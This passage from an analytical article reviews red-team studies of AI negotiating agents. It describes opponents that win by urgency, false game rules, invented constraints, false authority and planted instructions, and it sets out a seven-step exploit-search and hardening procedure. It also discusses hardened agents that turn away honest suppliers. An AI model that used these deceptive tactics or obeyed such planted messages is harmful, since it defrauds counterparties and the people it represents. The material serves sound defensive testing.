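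In the main game, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 points. If they agree, each player's profit is their share minus 30, so the two profits add up to 40. Without a deal, both get 0. The table shows average profits. The last column shows targets with extra rules in their prompts.

| Target | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after the search | Target's profit after the search | Target's profit with extra rules |
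|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the opponent got about half the surplus from every target. Afterwards, it took 95 of the 100 points from GPT-OSS-120B, which accepted 5 points for a deal that cost it 30 points. Every target would have done better on average by refusing all offers.

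If every game ends in a deal, the two profits after the search must add up to 40. They do for the first five targets, but for GPT-5.2, in the last row, they add up to 26. The paper's appendix doesn't explain the difference, but the total would be exactly 26 if 7 of the 20 games ended without a deal. That would also roughly account for GPT-5.2's reported margin of error, which is much wider than the other models'. If this is right, GPT-5.2 walked away from about a third of the games and lost an average of 20 points in the others. It would then be better than most of the targets at refusing, but not much better at judging the deals it accepted.

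The opponent's profit also rose against all six targets in the other three games. In the auction, two bidders who each value an item at 30 submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder pays its own bid. In the trade, the opponent is a buyer who values a service at 80, and the target is a seller whose cost is 40. In the shared project, each player gains 70 if their contributions add up to at least 100. The table shows the opponent's average profit before and after the search.

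| Game | Against GPT-OSS-120B | Against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | 12.2 → 29.15 | 7.62 → 16.80 |
| Trade | 29.1 → 60.26 | 17.85 → 36.75 |
| Shared project | 14.5 → 70.00 | 16.5 → 31.30 |

The opponent won the auction against GPT-OSS-120B while paying less than 1 on average. In the shared project, the opponent contributed nothing, and GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 for something it valued at 70.

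To see how the opponent did this, Wang and colleagues grouped its messages by wording and had a language model label the groups. The tactics included urgency, false rules about how the game worked, invented constraints on what the opponent could pay, and false claims of authority. Some groups were ordinary bargaining, such as offering an even split.

Wang and colleagues stress that the opponent relied mainly on negotiation rather than planted instructions. But the groups of tactics in their appendix include planted instructions in all four games and don't show how much each tactic earned. The difference between negotiation and planted instructions matters to a developer because software can separate a supplier's messages from genuine system notices, which makes a false notice easier to catch than a false deadline.

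### Rules distilled from lost games

Wang and colleagues also used the lost games to improve the targets. They picked the games in which the target had lost points or, in the auction, the opponent had made a profit of at least 25. They gave these games to the target model, which summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then put the rules at the start of the target's prompt and ran the target against the same opponent.

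With these rules, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit in the bargaining game rose from −25 to +7, and every other target also went from a loss to a profit. In the auction, the opponent no longer made a profit of 25 or more in any game. The rules came from mistakes this model had made, unlike a general warning to be suspicious.

But a target that refused every offer would also improve, from −25 to 0. That accounts for 25 points of GPT-OSS-120B's 32-point improvement, so only the other 7 are evidence that it could still make worthwhile deals. MiniMax-M2.5's profit of 1.55 is barely better than the 0 it would earn by refusing every offer. The rules also didn't restore what the targets had earned before the search. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 19.5 in its early games, assuming they all ended in a deal.

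Wang and colleagues didn't test the improved targets with honest partners or with the original opponent, which had usually settled for about half the surplus. So the experiment can't show how many fair deals the rules would prevent. For example, a rule against accepting offers with deadlines would stop many of the opponent's tactics but would also turn away honest suppliers who set deadlines.

The improved targets also faced an opponent that had optimised its strategy against their old prompts, so a new search might find another weakness. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most of the improved targets held up against newly optimised opponents, while a minority of cases needed more rounds of improvement, but they give no figures.

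### Generating unfamiliar tactics

A search that selects tactics by profit can only choose among those it tries, and if it starts from a plain prompt, it may never reach the strangest ones. Microsoft researchers instead generated a huge variety of tactics without adapting them to a target.

Huang, Payne and colleagues had already tested agents against six types of attack in a simulated marketplace (InfoQ, 2025). Some smaller models were very vulnerable to planted instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. When the researchers simply asked a model for hostile tactics, it produced standard ones, such as opening with an extreme price. To find tactics that people wouldn't think of, they gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes (*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, 2026). The model turned each article into about 12 negotiation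 tactics, roughly 30,000 in total.

They tested the tactics in a reduced version of the marketplace with one buyer and one seller. The seller had 10 coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean left both better off, and the seller made a loss if it accepted less than $4. GPT-5.1 played the buyer and used one of the tactics in a negotiation of up to five turns.

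| Seller | Interactions in which the seller made a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

None of these sellers had a defence. When GPT-5.1 played itself for 1,000 games without the tactics, neither side made a loss. The true loss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the evidence of harm is much stronger for Qwen3-4B than for the two larger models.

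Huang and colleagues suggest that the odd tactics work because safety training concentrates on tricks that fool people. The models recognised and resisted familiar tricks, such as appeals to authority. But many of the odd tactics are of the same kinds that Wang and colleagues' opponent found, including false rules, urgency and invented payment limits, and differ mainly in the stories around them.

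The 0.5% is also an average over unselected tactics, whereas a fraudster would reuse the few that worked. Huang and colleagues didn't report how often the successful tactics worked when repeated, so some losses may have been due to chance. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining game, searches of only about 60 prompts, each adapted to its target, did far more damage, although the game and most of the models were different.

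Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents, with and without a defensive prompt, on buying a product or arranging a meeting for a user. The basic prompt describes only the agent's role and tools, while the defensive prompt also tells it to consult every source and argue for the best outcome for its user. The score runs from 0, when the other side gets all the available value, to 1, when the user does. The defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in the marketplace and 0.21 in scheduling, but it hardly helped GPT-4.1. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but their marketplace scores stayed close to 0.

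The benchmark also includes hostile partners, some of which use generated tactics. Buyer agents refused hostile sellers more often than scheduling agents refused hostile requests. The buyers nearly always completed deals with ordinary sellers, which suggests they had some ability to tell the two apart. When they did negotiate with hostile sellers, they scored about as low as with ordinary ones. This doesn't show resistance, because the buyers were already giving away almost everything, and a price slightly above the user's limit scores 0, just like a price far above it. Microsoft Research describes these results without separating the two prompts, so they don't establish whether the defensive prompt helps against generated tactics.

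### The test as a procedure

A developer can combine the two methods, using varied sources to generate tactics and profit to select among them. For the buyer agent, the full test has seven steps:

1. Freeze the agent, including the model version, prompt, tools, partner records and any limits in code.
2. Run it with honest suppliers, including some with real deadlines, and with an exploiter that hasn't searched for anything. Record the share of each that the agent pays, and what the company earns.
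3. Let an opponent search for the most profitable strategy, with a fixed budget of attempts. Give it the options a real supplier has, such as delivering small orders first or returning under a new name.
4. Run the winning strategy in new games to measure how well it really works.
5. Harden the agent, using the lost games to write rules, add checks or set limits in code.
6. Start a new search with the same budget against the hardened agent. Keep the old winners as a separate test, in case a later change lets them work again.
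7. Rerun the honest suppliers, including some that nobody looked at while writing the rules. Then return to step 5 or stop.

The opponent needs a goal it will pursue. Some of Squire's seller models refused to run the scam, and an agent tested only against such models will look safer than it is. A profit goal may avoid this problem. *AREG*, a study of a game in which one model tries to extract resources from another, found that models that refused to act as scammers still used the same deception when asked to be friendly fundraisers. It also found that skill at extracting resources was only weakly correlated with skill at resisting (0.33), so a developer shouldn't assume that a model that bargains well will also defend itself well.

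The invented results below show why the last two steps matter. One supplier in five is exploitative, and earnings are in hundreds of dollars per supplier on the valve order.

| Version of the agent | Honest suppliers paid | Old opponent paid | New opponent paid | Earnings with old opponent | Earnings with new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 20% | 80% | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| After first hardening | 85% | 10% | 50% | 6.0 | 2.8 |
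| After second hardening | 60% | 5% | 30% | 4.4 | 2.4 |

A developer who tested only against the old opponent, the one that existed before the latest search, would think the original agent earned $560 per supplier, but a determined exploiter would cut this to $80. The second hardening reduces wrongful trust again, but it drives away so many honest suppliers that the company earns less. The developer should keep the version from the first hardening, or look for a change that helps the agent tell honest suppliers from dishonest ones.

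Twenty games per condition, as in *Profit is the Red Team*, are enough to detect a fall from +20 to −25, but not a moderate loss of honest trade. A drop from 90% to 80% in the share of honest suppliers that the agent pays has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 suppliers in each test, and 5 points with 100. The developer should devote more of the test budget to honest partners than these researchers did.

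A failed search for an exploit doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because a longer search or a stronger opponent might succeed. The developer should report the number of attempts and the opponent's model along with the result. The same caution applies to the reciprocating agents that newly trained opponents failed to exploit.

### When the rules of the exchange should protect the agent

Hardening and caution both try to make the agent harder to fool. Another approach is to change the exchange so that an exploiter gains less by fooling the agent. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested several ways of doing this in a simulated market of 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods and needed the other two. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours and could accept an offer, reject it or take the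 goods and deliver nothing.

The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added 4 attackers after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and another 8 after round 150. At first, these attackers followed a fixed program that always cheated. The table shows the average honest agent's total earnings under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | How it works | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides hand it over | 1,556 |
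| Choice of neighbours | Agents can cut links to cheats and request new links | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends agents that break its rules | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No added arrangement | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Two agents can sign a deal with a penalty of 6 for breaking it | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a running score of each agent's past trades | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim can pay 1 to file a complaint and receive 3 if it succeeds | 852 |
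| Punishment | An agent can pay 1 to make another agent lose 3 | 685 |

Mediation did best because it was free to use and neither side could cheat once both had handed a trade to the mediator. Punishing a cheat leaves the punisher worse off but benefits everyone, so Ng and Shen suggest that agents left it to others. In CoopEval, agents earned more with contracts than with mediation, but here contracts did worse than messages alone. Agents often rejected contracts or let them expire, and they completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone and 8,330 with mediation.

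Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market. They replaced the fixed attackers with language models and revised the attackers' prompt six times, learning from each version's failures. The goal was to harm the honest agents, not to make a profit. The best version combined unverifiable claims about other agents' motives with decoy offers that wasted the honest agents' time. In rounds 51 to 100, it cut trade between honest agents by 28.5% compared with the fixed attackers. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 1,350, 13.3% less than with the fixed attackers.

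The 13.3% doesn't measure the total harm from the attack, because the comparison already included 16 cheats. Ng and Shen never ran the optimised attack in a market without a mediator, although their own definition of robustness requires that comparison, so the mediator may have greatly limited the damage or the attack may have been weak. They ran each version only once, and the first attack prompt raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, so chance could account for much of the difference between versions.

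Mediation should hold up for a simpler reason. A company's loss from exploitative suppliers depends on how often its agent trusts them (F) and how much it loses each time (l). An opponent that searches for better messages can raise F, but it can't raise l if the rules of the exchange fix l.

Suppose a payment service holds the company's $4,000 until the valves arrive and charges $120. If nothing arrives, the company gets its money back and loses only $100 through the delay. In hundreds of dollars, using the service with every supplier earns

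10(1 − p) − p − 1.2 = 8.8 − 11p

When 20% of suppliers are exploitative, the service earns 6.6 and the imperfect laboratory check earns 4.6. If exploiters find a way to pass the check every time, the check earns −1.8, while the service still earns 6.6. Paying directly is better than using the service only when fewer than about 3% of suppliers are exploitative, and refusing everybody is better only when more than 80% are.

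An adaptive supplier will then look for a weakness in the service. If the service releases the money on delivery, the supplier can ship a box of useless valves, and the company loses the whole payment as before. The service would have to hold the money until the company had tested some of the valves, but an honest supplier would then need protection from a buyer that falsely reports a failure. The developer should include the service's rules in the search, because exploiting them may be easier than fooling the agent.

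Rules are most useful when software can check whether both sides kept the agreement and when the fee is small compared with the loss it prevents. They also suit limits that the agent should never cross. In the bargaining game, a line of code that rejected any share below 30 would have stopped every losing deal, whatever the opponent wrote. The pump company can also use code to reject any price above the $5,000 its usual supplier charges. But code can't check whether valves will fail in two years, and a $120 fee would exceed the $100 saved on an order a tenth of the size, so the company still needs a cautious agent for those decisions.

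A rule, like a check, protects the company only if the supplier doesn't control it. In tests on a network of agents, Microsoft Research found that an attacker could take over the way agents checked one another's claims, so that the checks reinforced falsehoods. A fraudulent supplier could likewise suggest a payment service that it runs. The company should therefore choose the service before any supplier writes, and the buyer agent should not be able to change it.
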